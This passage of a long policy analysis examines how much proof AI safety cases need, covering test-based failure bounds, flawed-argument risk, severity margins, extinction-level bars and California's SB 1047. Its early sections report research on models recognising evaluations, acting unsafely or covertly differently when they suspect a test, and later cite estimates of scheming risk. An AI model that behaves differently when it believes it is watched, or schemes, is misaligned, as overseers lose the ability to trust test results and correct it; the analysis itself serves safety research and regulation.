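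The 3/n rule works only if the trials resemble real use closely enough for the failure rate to be the same. Littlewood and Strigini knew of industrial cases in which engineers had managed this. It is harder with AI because criminals choose their requests to get around the safeguards, and users keep finding new uses for a model. Unlike flight software, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

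Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, though Anthropic has released newer models since.

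These scores show what models can do when someone asks them. How often they think about it unprompted is a separate question, and the answers vary a lot:

- *The Evaluation Differential (2026)* cites signs of recognition in a model's internal activity in about 26 percent of problems from a well-known coding test, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in roughly 9 percent of transcripts.
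- *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. Where the reasoning was visible, it contained such suspicions in 19 percent of dangerous tasks that needed a single response, and in 6 percent of those in which the model controlled the robot step by step.
- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but treats its count as a minimum.

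A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counts of how often models write that they are being tested probably miss some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness (2026)* warns that these counts may be unreliable for this reason.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo*, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the others. This is only a correlation, and the effect wasn't consistent. In one episode, a model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then poured the dangerous liquid anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites better evidence of cause and effect, an experiment in which researchers changed the rate of covert actions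 by inserting thoughts about being tested into a model's reasoning or removing them. Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is, since it may behave worse than usual if it realises that a simulation has no real consequences.

Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Out of 3,000 clean trials, only about 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it treats the situation as real. This raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If it recognises every test, the clean trials give no bound at all, however many there are. A developer that relies on test results should therefore also have to report how easily the model can recognise the tests, which Li and colleagues' method can measure for each test.

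### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

Reviewers can check every part of a safety case and still miss a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this matters most for very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, so the real risk is about 1,000 times the reported one. In an earlier example, 1 percent of doubt swamped a limit of one in ten million in the same way.

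More than one argument in a thousand may be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

They also describe a mistake in a real safety report. Before an American particle collider started up in 2000, physicists examined whether it might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. They put the chance below two in a billion per year, partly because similar natural collisions hadn't destroyed planets or stars. Five years after the collider started up, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. Anyone who asks the question must live on a planet that has survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in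 a trillion, but the experts who approved the collider had missed the flaw.

Extremely small risk estimates deserve suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure that the physics and the calculations contain no mistake, even though the collider may well be perfectly safe.

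One objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no safety case could be good enough. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, and they praise the Large Hadron Collider's analysis for doing this. Physicists expected any tiny black holes to evaporate. They also expected that black holes that could not evaporate would keep their electric charge. If both expectations were wrong, natural black holes of the same kind would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

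The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, P(X | not A), is the hardest quantity to estimate and the one a developer can do most about. If the argument had a 1 percent chance of being flawed, that chance of catastrophe would have to be below one in 100,000 to keep the total risk under one in ten million. The developer could reduce it by limiting who can use the model or by keeping a reliable way to switch the model off. Those measures would need their own evidence, but they would help even if nobody had spotted the flaw.

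### Whether to use the numbers at all

Many safety engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues describe a review in which Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway concluded that methods for calculating this confidence "require further validation" before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. The people who proposed the methods had mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them by experiment or against past cases, and some methods could give implausible results.

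In another study that Barrett and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods, five had no clear opinion and one had a positive view. The critics doubted that anyone could reduce complicated evidence to a single number, or that the results would be trustworthy. The practitioner with a positive view had used Bayesian networks, which diagram how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another, and had found that experts could supply useful estimates. The sample is small, but it consists of the people who would have to do the calculations.

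Bloomfield and Rushby don't think Graydon and Holloway's criticisms apply to Assurance 2.0. They calculate probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument sound, so a high score can't make up for a bad argument, and their calculations are conservative. But they accept that the final percentage means little in itself. They recommend using the figures to compare versions of an argument or to find its weakest part, and mainly for less critical systems. This is awkward for a standard of proof that rises with the severity of harm, because it needs the figures most where the possible harm is worst.

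Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer make the opposite complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which publishes it as their view and not the institute's. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none said how much remaining risk was acceptable or explained how the company would estimate it. They also inserted words they thought the companies had left out, such as "we believe" where Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its current models. Some of these frameworks were already old at the time, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced theirs, so the criticism may not apply to the current versions.

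Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a number, even if it is a guess, and update it later. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of a catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They expect honest figures for AI to look alarming, and they think this is why companies don't publish them.

These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Graydon and Holloway object to approving a system because of a calculated figure, while Collman and colleagues want a figure that other people can attack. A board could respect both views by refusing a case when the numbers are low, but not approving one just because they are high. If a developer's own estimates give only 20 percent confidence in a vital claim, the board should send the case back and ask which doubts lowered it. If they give 99.9 percent, the board should ask where each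 figure came from and what would happen if the argument were wrong.

The board also has to understand the answers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even if nobody at the company understands them. It proposes requiring the decision-maker to explain the safety case, predict how the system would behave if conditions changed, challenge the argument and say what they don't understand. The paper describes tests of these abilities, but they have not yet been tried on real decision-makers.

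## Counting severity twice, in the risk limit and in the evidence required

Because a catastrophe would be so bad, a board might tolerate only a tiny chance of one and also want to be unusually sure of the developer's estimate of that chance. The developer could object that this counts severity twice, and ask why the board should want more confidence when the risk limit is already lower because the harm is worse.

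Judges and engineers differ on whether severity should count twice. In *Re S-B*, the gravity of the harm affected only how likely it had to be to justify acting, whereas in aviation severity affects both the permitted failure rate and the software level. Barrett and colleagues agree with the engineers and think confidence in a safety claim needs to rise as a system becomes more critical to safety. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) noticed that people seem to expect this of critical systems in general, and derived a formula that helps to show when the expectation is justified.

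### The worst case that a claim allows

British experts ran into the problem in the early 1990s, when they assessed the software of a safety system for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needed it). The experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be good enough, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system.

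In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some of the experts' reasoning seemed to be that if they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could claim only one in 1,000 and treat that as true. Bishop and colleagues wanted to know how confident the experts would have to be for this to work.

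Suppose reviewers consider a claim that the chance of a harm is below y, and there is a probability x that the claim is false. If they know nothing else, the worst they can assume is that the chance is right at y if the claim is true, and that the harm is certain if the claim is false. Weighing the two gives

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

This is the flawed-argument formula from Ord and colleagues, assuming that catastrophe is certain if the argument fails. For the reactor, y is one in 10,000 and the total must be one in 1,000, so x can be at most about 0.0009. The experts would have to be 99.91 percent sure of the stronger claim before they could treat the weaker one as certain. Both x and y have to be smaller than the total, so a very small y can't make up for a large x.

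### Two harms under one target

A limit published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can serve as an example of a target. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the limit to accidents of other sizes by keeping the number of deaths times the frequency constant, at 0.01 deaths a year. HSE warned that its limit might not suit even a burst dam, so the limit is not evidence of HSE's view on AI.

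Suppose a regulator nevertheless applies a limit of 0.01 expected deaths a year to each of two harms from an AI model, one that would kill 100 people and one that would kill a million.

| | 100 deaths | 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Total chance allowed per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Worst-case chance if the developer is 95% sure of meeting that limit | About 5% | About 5% |
| Worst-case expected deaths per year | About 5 | About 50,000 |
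| Confidence needed if doubt takes up half the total | 99.995% | 99.9999995% |

At 95 percent confidence, a risk limit of one in 10,000 and a limit 10,000 times stricter both leave a worst-case probability of harm of about 5 percent. To benefit much from the stricter limit, the regulator also has to require more confidence that the system meets it.

Severity now affects both x and y, but it is counted only once because the two are added. A household that halves both its rent and its food bill halves its spending on the two, rather than quartering it. In the same way, dividing both x and y by 10,000 divides their total by 10,000, which is how many times more people the larger harm would kill.

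The required confidence is extreme, though. Bloomfield and colleagues thought experts were unlikely to claim more than 99.999 percent confidence, and that others wouldn't believe them if they did. A British study group on nuclear software discussed adding a looser principle to the existing one that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Assessors would also have to be as confident as is reasonably practicable, but regulators hadn't adopted this principle by 2011. It avoids impossible figures, but if better evidence were impracticable, a developer could satisfy it with 95 percent confidence that its system wouldn't kill a million people. The regulator would therefore still need a limit on the total risk.

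### What a record of safe operation adds

Bishop and colleagues concluded that their worst-case formula is too conservative to be useful when it relies only on experts' initial beliefs. A short record of safe operation makes the worst-case estimate much lower. Suppose an expert is 95 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. The worst-case probability of failure per demand starts at about 5 percent. After 50 demands without a failure, it falls to about 0.09 percent, less than twice the rate the expert claimed.

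It falls so fast because a system that was certain to fail would have failed the first time. This assumes that the 50 demands resemble real ones and that somebody would notice any failure. The worst case never falls below the original claim, however long the record gets, unless the expert also started with some belief that the system might be perfect.

A developer could use this result for a shutdown system, which it can test in 50 emergency drills before releasing a model, but not for the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the developer is 95 percent sure that the yearly chance of the million-death harm is below one in 200 million. By the same method, it would need nearly four million years without a catastrophe to bring the worst-case yearly chance down to one in 100 million.

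### When a false claim doesn't mean certain harm

A safety claim can be false without making harm certain. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge how often a safety system would fail. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands. The worst-case formula converts that confidence into a failure rate of about 11 percent, but the experts' full range of beliefs implied an average of only about 1 percent.

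If reviewers can show that the chance of harm is at most z even when the claim is false, the total is at most

(1 − x)y + xz

Whether confidence has to rise with severity then depends on what determines z.

Bloomfield and colleagues mention that one might be sure a claim is wrong by no more than a factor of 100. In that case z is 100y, and with 95 percent confidence the total is about 6y. The regulator could accept 95 percent confidence for both harms and set each risk limit at about a sixth of the total allowed. If it also demanded 99.9 percent confidence for the larger harm without relaxing the risk limit, the total for that harm would be less than a fifth of what is allowed, and the developer would be right to complain that severity had been counted twice.

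Now suppose instead z is one in 1,000 a year for both harms, whatever the developer claimed. If the risk limit takes up half the total, the confidence required is 95 percent for the harm that kills 100 people and 99.9995 percent for the harm that kills a million. Confidence has to rise with severity in this case, although both figures are less extreme than those in the table.

A fixed z seems more realistic for AI. If testers wrongly conclude that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, the chance of an attack depends on how many people want to attack and what else stands in their way, not on the risk claimed in the safety case. The factor of 100 would require that a developer who claims a lower risk also faces a lower risk when the claim is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves call such assumptions harder to defend.

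### How to tell whether severity counts twice

A drafter can check a rule for double-counting by comparing the expected deaths it permits from a smaller harm and a larger one. For each harm, this is the number of deaths multiplied by the total chance of harm the rule permits, allowing for uncertainty in the risk estimate. If the two figures are equal, the rule gives each death equal weight and counts severity once. If the figure is lower for the larger harm, the rule includes an extra safety margin for that harm.

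Suppose one office sets the risk limit for the million-death harm and another sets the required confidence. If they split the total of one in 100 million equally, each gets one in 200 million. Each office then makes its figure ten times smaller because so many people would die. The total falls to one in a billion, and the expected deaths fall from 0.01 a year to 0.001. Each death in the larger disaster now counts ten times as much as a death in the smaller one, though neither office may have intended that.

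The problem gets worse if an analyst has already inflated the death estimate. If the best estimate was 100,000 deaths and the analyst wrote down a million to be safe, the target should have allowed a total chance of one in 10 million, but the final rule is 100 times stricter.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a safety margin in the risk limit that grows as the harm becomes more serious and harder to reverse, while Barrett and colleagues want the required confidence to rise with severity. Both recommendations are reasonable, but a drafter who adopted them separately could easily tighten the requirements on developers twice for the same severity.

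### Reasons to be more cautious anyway

A regulator may want each death in a larger disaster to count for more, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals or bring down a government. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule under which the permitted probability falls by a factor of 100 for each tenfold rise in deaths. If the rule were extended far beyond its intended use, the limit for a million deaths would be 100 million times stricter than the limit for 100 deaths, although the harm is only 10,000 times larger. HSE preferred to use expected deaths, and its guidance reports that researchers had recently questioned explicit formulas of this kind.

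Irreversibility is a better reason for extra caution about extinction, because nobody would be left to rebuild and future generations would never exist. A count of deaths leaves out these losses, so a regulator could justify adding a margin for them. But if the regulator's estimate of the harm already includes the lost future, the margin would count that loss twice.

Some people also dislike unknown odds, or ambiguity. Many would rather bet on a jar with 50 red and 50 black balls than on a jar with 100 balls in unknown proportions, even if they can choose the winning colour. A board might similarly prefer a well-measured risk of one in 10,000 to a guess that averages one in 10,000. That preference is defensible for a decision that can't be repeated or reversed, but it is a poor reason to add a margin to the worst-case formula, which already assumes that harm is certain whenever the claim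 is false.

### Why the margin should be visible

A hidden margin can mislead the people who rely on the result. The Nuclear Institute's guide *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases* warns that analysts who combine several cautious inputs can get a "ridiculously unrealistic" answer without knowing it, and that too much caution, like too little, can make things less safe. HSE notes that decisions based on unrealistic worst cases can alarm the public unnecessarily or cost far more than they are worth.

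For AI, hidden margins would also make it hard to compare models. A careful developer that padded every estimate could look more dangerous than a careless one that guessed. Board members who suspected padding might divide the estimated risk by ten, which would be wrong whenever the analysts had given their best estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats the comparison of estimated risk with the guidelines as particularly important, and expects its staff and licensees to consider how uncertainty could affect the result.

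HSE's rules on safety spending include an explicit margin that operators can dispute. In 2008 the regulator valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. An operator whose site's risk is close to the intolerable level may have to spend several times that amount per death prevented. One suggested maximum is ten times, or £16.5 million, though HSE admitted that it was unclear how the multiple should change with the risk.

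A drafter of an AI rule could do the same by putting the margin in the target. For irreversible harms, the rule might lower the target from 0.01 expected deaths a year to 0.001 and give the reason for the factor of ten. The risk limit and the required confidence would both follow from the new target, with no further margin added to either. Anyone who thought a factor of ten was too large, or far too small for extinction, could then challenge it directly.

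## Whether near-certainty for extinction-level harm amounts to a ban

If a regulator sets a very strict target for extinction, it may turn out that no developer can meet it. Some critics therefore regard a graded bar as a ban in disguise. Their argument has three steps:

1. Extinction is an unlimited loss, so the required probability of safety is 100 percent.
2. No existing method can make anyone 100 percent sure that an advanced AI system is safe.
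3. The rule therefore forbids every advanced AI system.

None of these is quite right, but a weaker version of the argument holds for the most capable systems.

### How large a loss extinction is

Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in an ordinary risk assessment would appear to be infinite. If L is infinite, the formula L/(L + B) gives 100 percent, so a one-in-a-trillion doubt is enough to forbid a release.

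But an infinite loss would also rule out holding the model back, because there is some tiny chance that the model would have helped stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If both choices risk an infinite loss, a decision-maker can't use the formula to compare them, and so needs a finite figure, however large.

Suppose extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive, and releasing a safe system now instead of later would save one million lives. The bar is

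8,000,000,000 / 8,001,000,000 ≈ 99.99%

which allows about one chance in 8,000 of extinction. The million lives are only an assumption, and other assumptions move the bar a long way.

| Lives lost in extinction | Lives saved by proceeding now | Probability of safety needed | Doubt allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 10,000 | 99.9999% | 1 in 800,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 million | 99.99% | 1 in 8,000 |
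| 8 billion | 60 million | 99.3% | 1 in 134 |
| 1 trillion, including future generations | 1 million | 99.9999% | 1 in 1 million |

About 60 million people die each year, so the third row is the case where proceeding now would prevent every death in the world for a year.

Counting future generations doesn't always raise the required probability that a system is safe. Suppose a safe system would also reduce the chance of extinction from other causes by one in 1,000. That benefit alone is worth a thousandth of L, the loss from extinction, so the required probability is no higher than about 99.9 percent, however many future people L includes.

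The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist and arrives at a much lower standard of proof. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, because superintelligence might let people live far longer. In his simplest model, average life expectancy would rise even if the chance of catastrophe were 97 percent. But that average combines a small chance of an extremely long life with a near-certain early death, and few people would choose that for their children. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances.

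### Whether anyone can be 99.99 percent sure

Testing alone won't make anyone 99.99 percent sure that a highly capable model is safe, partly because the model may recognise the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute accepts that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They add that even researchers who want developers to prove safety concede that, in practice, developers can't show how their systems reach conclusions.

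Some researchers hope that mathematical proof will do better. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. The result might be a proof that covers every possible input, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

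Suppose a program controls an insulin pump. The world model describes how quickly insulin lowers blood sugar, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay above a dangerous level. The verifier proves that no sequence of readings can make the program give too large a dose. But if the world model ignores exercise, a patient who goes for a run might still collapse, even though the proof is correct.

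*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for a model of every future effect that matters to the specification, though not of the whole world, and preferably one that errs toward overestimating danger. That is reasonable for an insulin pump. For extinction, the model would have to cover what millions of people might do with a system's answers, and nobody knows how to build such a model.

The remaining doubt is therefore about the world model rather than the system. If experts are 99.9 percent sure that the world model is adequate, they see a one in 1,000 chance that it is not, which is ten times what the bar of 99.99 percent allows. The system would pass only if a faulty world model led to extinction less than one time in ten.

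*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that formal verification gives a 100 percent guarantee only under stated assumptions, and that current methods can't give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Feakins and colleagues are more pessimistic, because engineers have long doubted whether formal methods are practical even for much simpler software. Proofs about smaller components, such as the software that contains a model, are more realistic.

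No present method could show with 99.99 percent confidence that a system capable of killing everyone wouldn't do so, but most AI systems don't have that capability.

### Which systems the bar would stop

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of safety argument: the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures are strong enough, the system is trustworthy despite its capabilities, and credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is easy to make for a spam filter, because there is no plausible way for it to kill everyone, and its developer doesn't also need to show that it is trustworthy.

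Failing a test of a dangerous capability is also more informative than passing one. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that can may still be little use to a beginner. Many systems could therefore meet an extinction-level standard with evidence that is fairly easy to gather.

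A model can also be too dangerous for general release without threatening extinction. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. Cyberattacks may be part of a plausible route to extinction, but an inability argument can still succeed if the model lacks something else that every such route needs.

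As models improve, the argument that they lack the capability to kill everyone will probably fall short of the standard before they gain that capability. Evaluators have to be 99.99 percent sure that a model lacks the capability and isn't just hiding it. If they were only 99 percent sure about a model that is in fact harmless, the standard would still block it. It would therefore amount to a ban on the most capable models, including some that are safe.

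The bar may be too lenient for less capable models. If 100 models a year each just met it, with a one in 8,000 chance of causing extinction, the combined chance would be about 1.2 percent a year. To hold the whole industry to one in 8,000 a year, a regulator would have to limit each model to about one in 800,000.

### A US law that allowed no risk

American food law shows what happens when a rule demands certainty. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney clause, which barred the FDA from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals at any dose. Congress soon extended it to colourings.

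Over the following decades, chemists learned to detect much smaller traces of chemicals, and toxicologists tested many more chemicals on animals. The wording stayed the same but came to forbid smaller and smaller risks. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin because rats that ate very large amounts developed bladder tumours. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and Congress stopped the ban after a public outcry. Scientists later concluded that the tumours arose in a way that doesn't happen in people.

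The FDA also tried to approve two dyes for cosmetics that it thought posed trivial risks. Its highest estimates of the lifetime risk of cancer were one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. If all 240 million or so Americans had faced risks that high, the first dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, and the second would have had about a one in 80 chance of causing even one. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the clause had no exception for trivial risks, so it barred both dyes despite the difference in their risks.

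For pesticides, the clause could make food more dangerous. Regulators had approved many older pesticides before modern cancer tests existed, and farmers kept using them while the clause blocked newer ones that were probably safer. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and required a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" instead. The Environmental Protection Agency has generally taken this to allow a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million. The original clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food, although the agency said the dye causes cancer in male rats in a way that doesn't occur in humans.

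An AI rule that banned every model with any ability to contribute to extinction would have the same fault. As tests improved, they would detect traces of that ability in more and more models. A numerical limit would avoid this, but the limit for pesticides is a poor guide to setting one. A one-in-a-million risk to each of 8 billion people means 8,000 deaths on average, whether it comes from cancer or from an AI system. But society could still change the rule after 8,000 separate cancer deaths, which it couldn't do after extinction.

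### Stopping where more safety is impracticable

British safety law has another way to avoid demanding certainty. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the idea in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. An employer may stop adding precautions when their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove, but the employer has to prove this.

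Feakins and colleagues suggest ALARP as a solution to the problem of infinite severity. A developer that had reduced the risk as far as was reasonable could release its system despite the remaining doubt. But ALARP also works only if the loss is finite. If extinction is infinitely bad, no cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, so the developer can never stop reducing the risk.

If extinction is counted as the loss of 8 billion lives, the principle gives a definite but demanding answer. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which is worth about £13 billion at HSE's figure of £1.65 million per life. If costs become grossly disproportionate only at ten times the benefit, a developer might have to spend about £130 billion to achieve that reduction.

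Delay also counts as a precaution. Suppose a developer has taken every other precaution it can and still puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent. If waiting a year would lead to one million deaths but lower the chance to 4 percent, it would save 80 million lives on average, and ALARP would require the developer to wait. If waiting wouldn't help, the developer could go ahead at 5 percent under ALARP alone. HSE avoids such results by treating some risks as intolerable except in exceptional circumstances, even when nobody can reduce them. A similar limit for extinction would again ban any system that exceeded it.

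### Accepting the ban

Some people think a ban is the right result. More than 71,000 have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. The first signatories, in October 2025, included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

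Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Castanet, *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*). He is right that the prohibition has conditions for ending it, but it would still work as a ban if no one could meet them.

The statement doesn't specify how sure the scientists must be. They could all agree that superintelligence would be safe while each was only 95 percent sure, and the remaining 5 percent doubt is 400 times as large as one in 8,000. The statement also requires public support, which evidence alone can't supply. Since everyone would bear the risk, people could reasonably refuse a gamble that experts thought worth taking.

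*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what such a prohibition might involve. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor runs above 10²², and restrict research on better training methods. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

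The limit is so low that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as it allows, and hardly anyone thinks that model could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would lift the restrictions once alignment research had years of success behind it and experts agreed that its methods worked on superintelligence, among other conditions. Meeting these conditions might take decades.

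The agreement's proponents admit that it would give up benefits from AI and create powers that governments could abuse. Whether a long halt is justified depends mostly on how many lives AI would otherwise save. If each year of delay led to one million deaths, a 20-year halt would lead to 20 million. Reducing the chance of extinction by only a quarter of a percentage point would justify that. But if superintelligence would prevent every death from the start, the same halt would lead to 1.2 billion deaths. That is more than the 800 million expected deaths from a 10 percent chance of extinction, so the halt would be a mistake if only people now alive are counted. Including future generations could reverse that conclusion.

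Other proposals come closer to a graded standard. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 declaration by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence but asks only for review and independent oversight of other highly autonomous systems that aren't obviously controllable. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which auditors would examine models above a computing threshold, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

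### Whether companies would hold back

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that AI companies probably wouldn't produce very strong safety cases in time. If companies built AI within four years that outperformed top human experts at nearly all work that can be done remotely, he thought they had less than a 20 percent chance of showing that the existential risk was very low. His example of a very low risk was 0.25 percent over a company's lifetime, which is 20 times as high as one in 8,000.

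He had two main reasons. The company would have to protect the model from the world's best-resourced government hackers, and it would have to rule out scheming. Even if all the available evidence looked good, he could imagine still putting the chance of scheming at about 3 percent. The company would then need another argument that reduced the risk by a further factor of about 12, such as one showing that its controls would stop a scheming model.

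He also didn't expect a company to stop work because it couldn't make the case. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes his view that even a looser threshold would only slightly change what companies do, particularly the less responsible ones. He didn't think a relatively careful company should necessarily stop, because it could use its own models to reduce the danger from its rivals.

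That last argument changes L, which measures the difference one release makes. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous system six months later, a company that holds back may only postpone the catastrophe, so its L is much smaller than 8 billion lives and its standard of proof is lower. Every company can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody holds back. A government that can stop all of them has to count the whole loss. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so even a national rule would face a weaker version of the same problem.

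## How AI laws, codes and company policies word the requirement

A rule that binds every developer needs wording that officials and judges can apply to a company they have never dealt with. California's legislators tried to write such a rule in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill used three different standards between March and August, and the reasons for the changes show how hard the wording is to get right.

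### California's search for a standard

SB 1047 covered only models that took enormous computing power to train. It applied to weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks or autonomous crimes that do at least $500 million of damage, and comparable harms. All of these belonged to a single severity class, so no draft required more proof for extinction than for a very expensive cyberattack.

The March draft, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) summarised, required developers to consider before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer also had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for what outside experts could do by modifying the model later.

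A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train the model if it protected the model from theft, built in a way to shut it down and wrote a safety protocol. It had to hold off only if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill's strictest standard of proof therefore determined who could skip these safeguards.

In April, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. SIIA (2024), a software trade group, joined nine other business groups in telling the state Senate that this was "a distinction without a difference". They also complained that developers would have to certify their safety determinations under penalty of perjury, though the required certainty was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". A developer that sincerely believed its model was safe would not have committed perjury by being wrong, so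 that threat was weaker than it sounds. But the groups' concern about the wording was reasonable, because nobody had explained how close to a hazardous capability was too close, or how large a margin was reasonable.

The June 5 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lowered the standard. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to one. The bill defined reasonable assurance as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes that week's amendments as a response to industry feedback.

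Suppose a developer was 95 percent sure that its model couldn't help with a mass-casualty attack. Under the March wording, the developer would have struggled to exclude the possibility, because a 5 percent chance remained. The June wording might have allowed the exemption, but we can't be sure, because its definition ruled out only a requirement for the very highest levels of confidence. One reviewer could have required 99 percent confidence and another 80 percent under the same definition of reasonable assurance.

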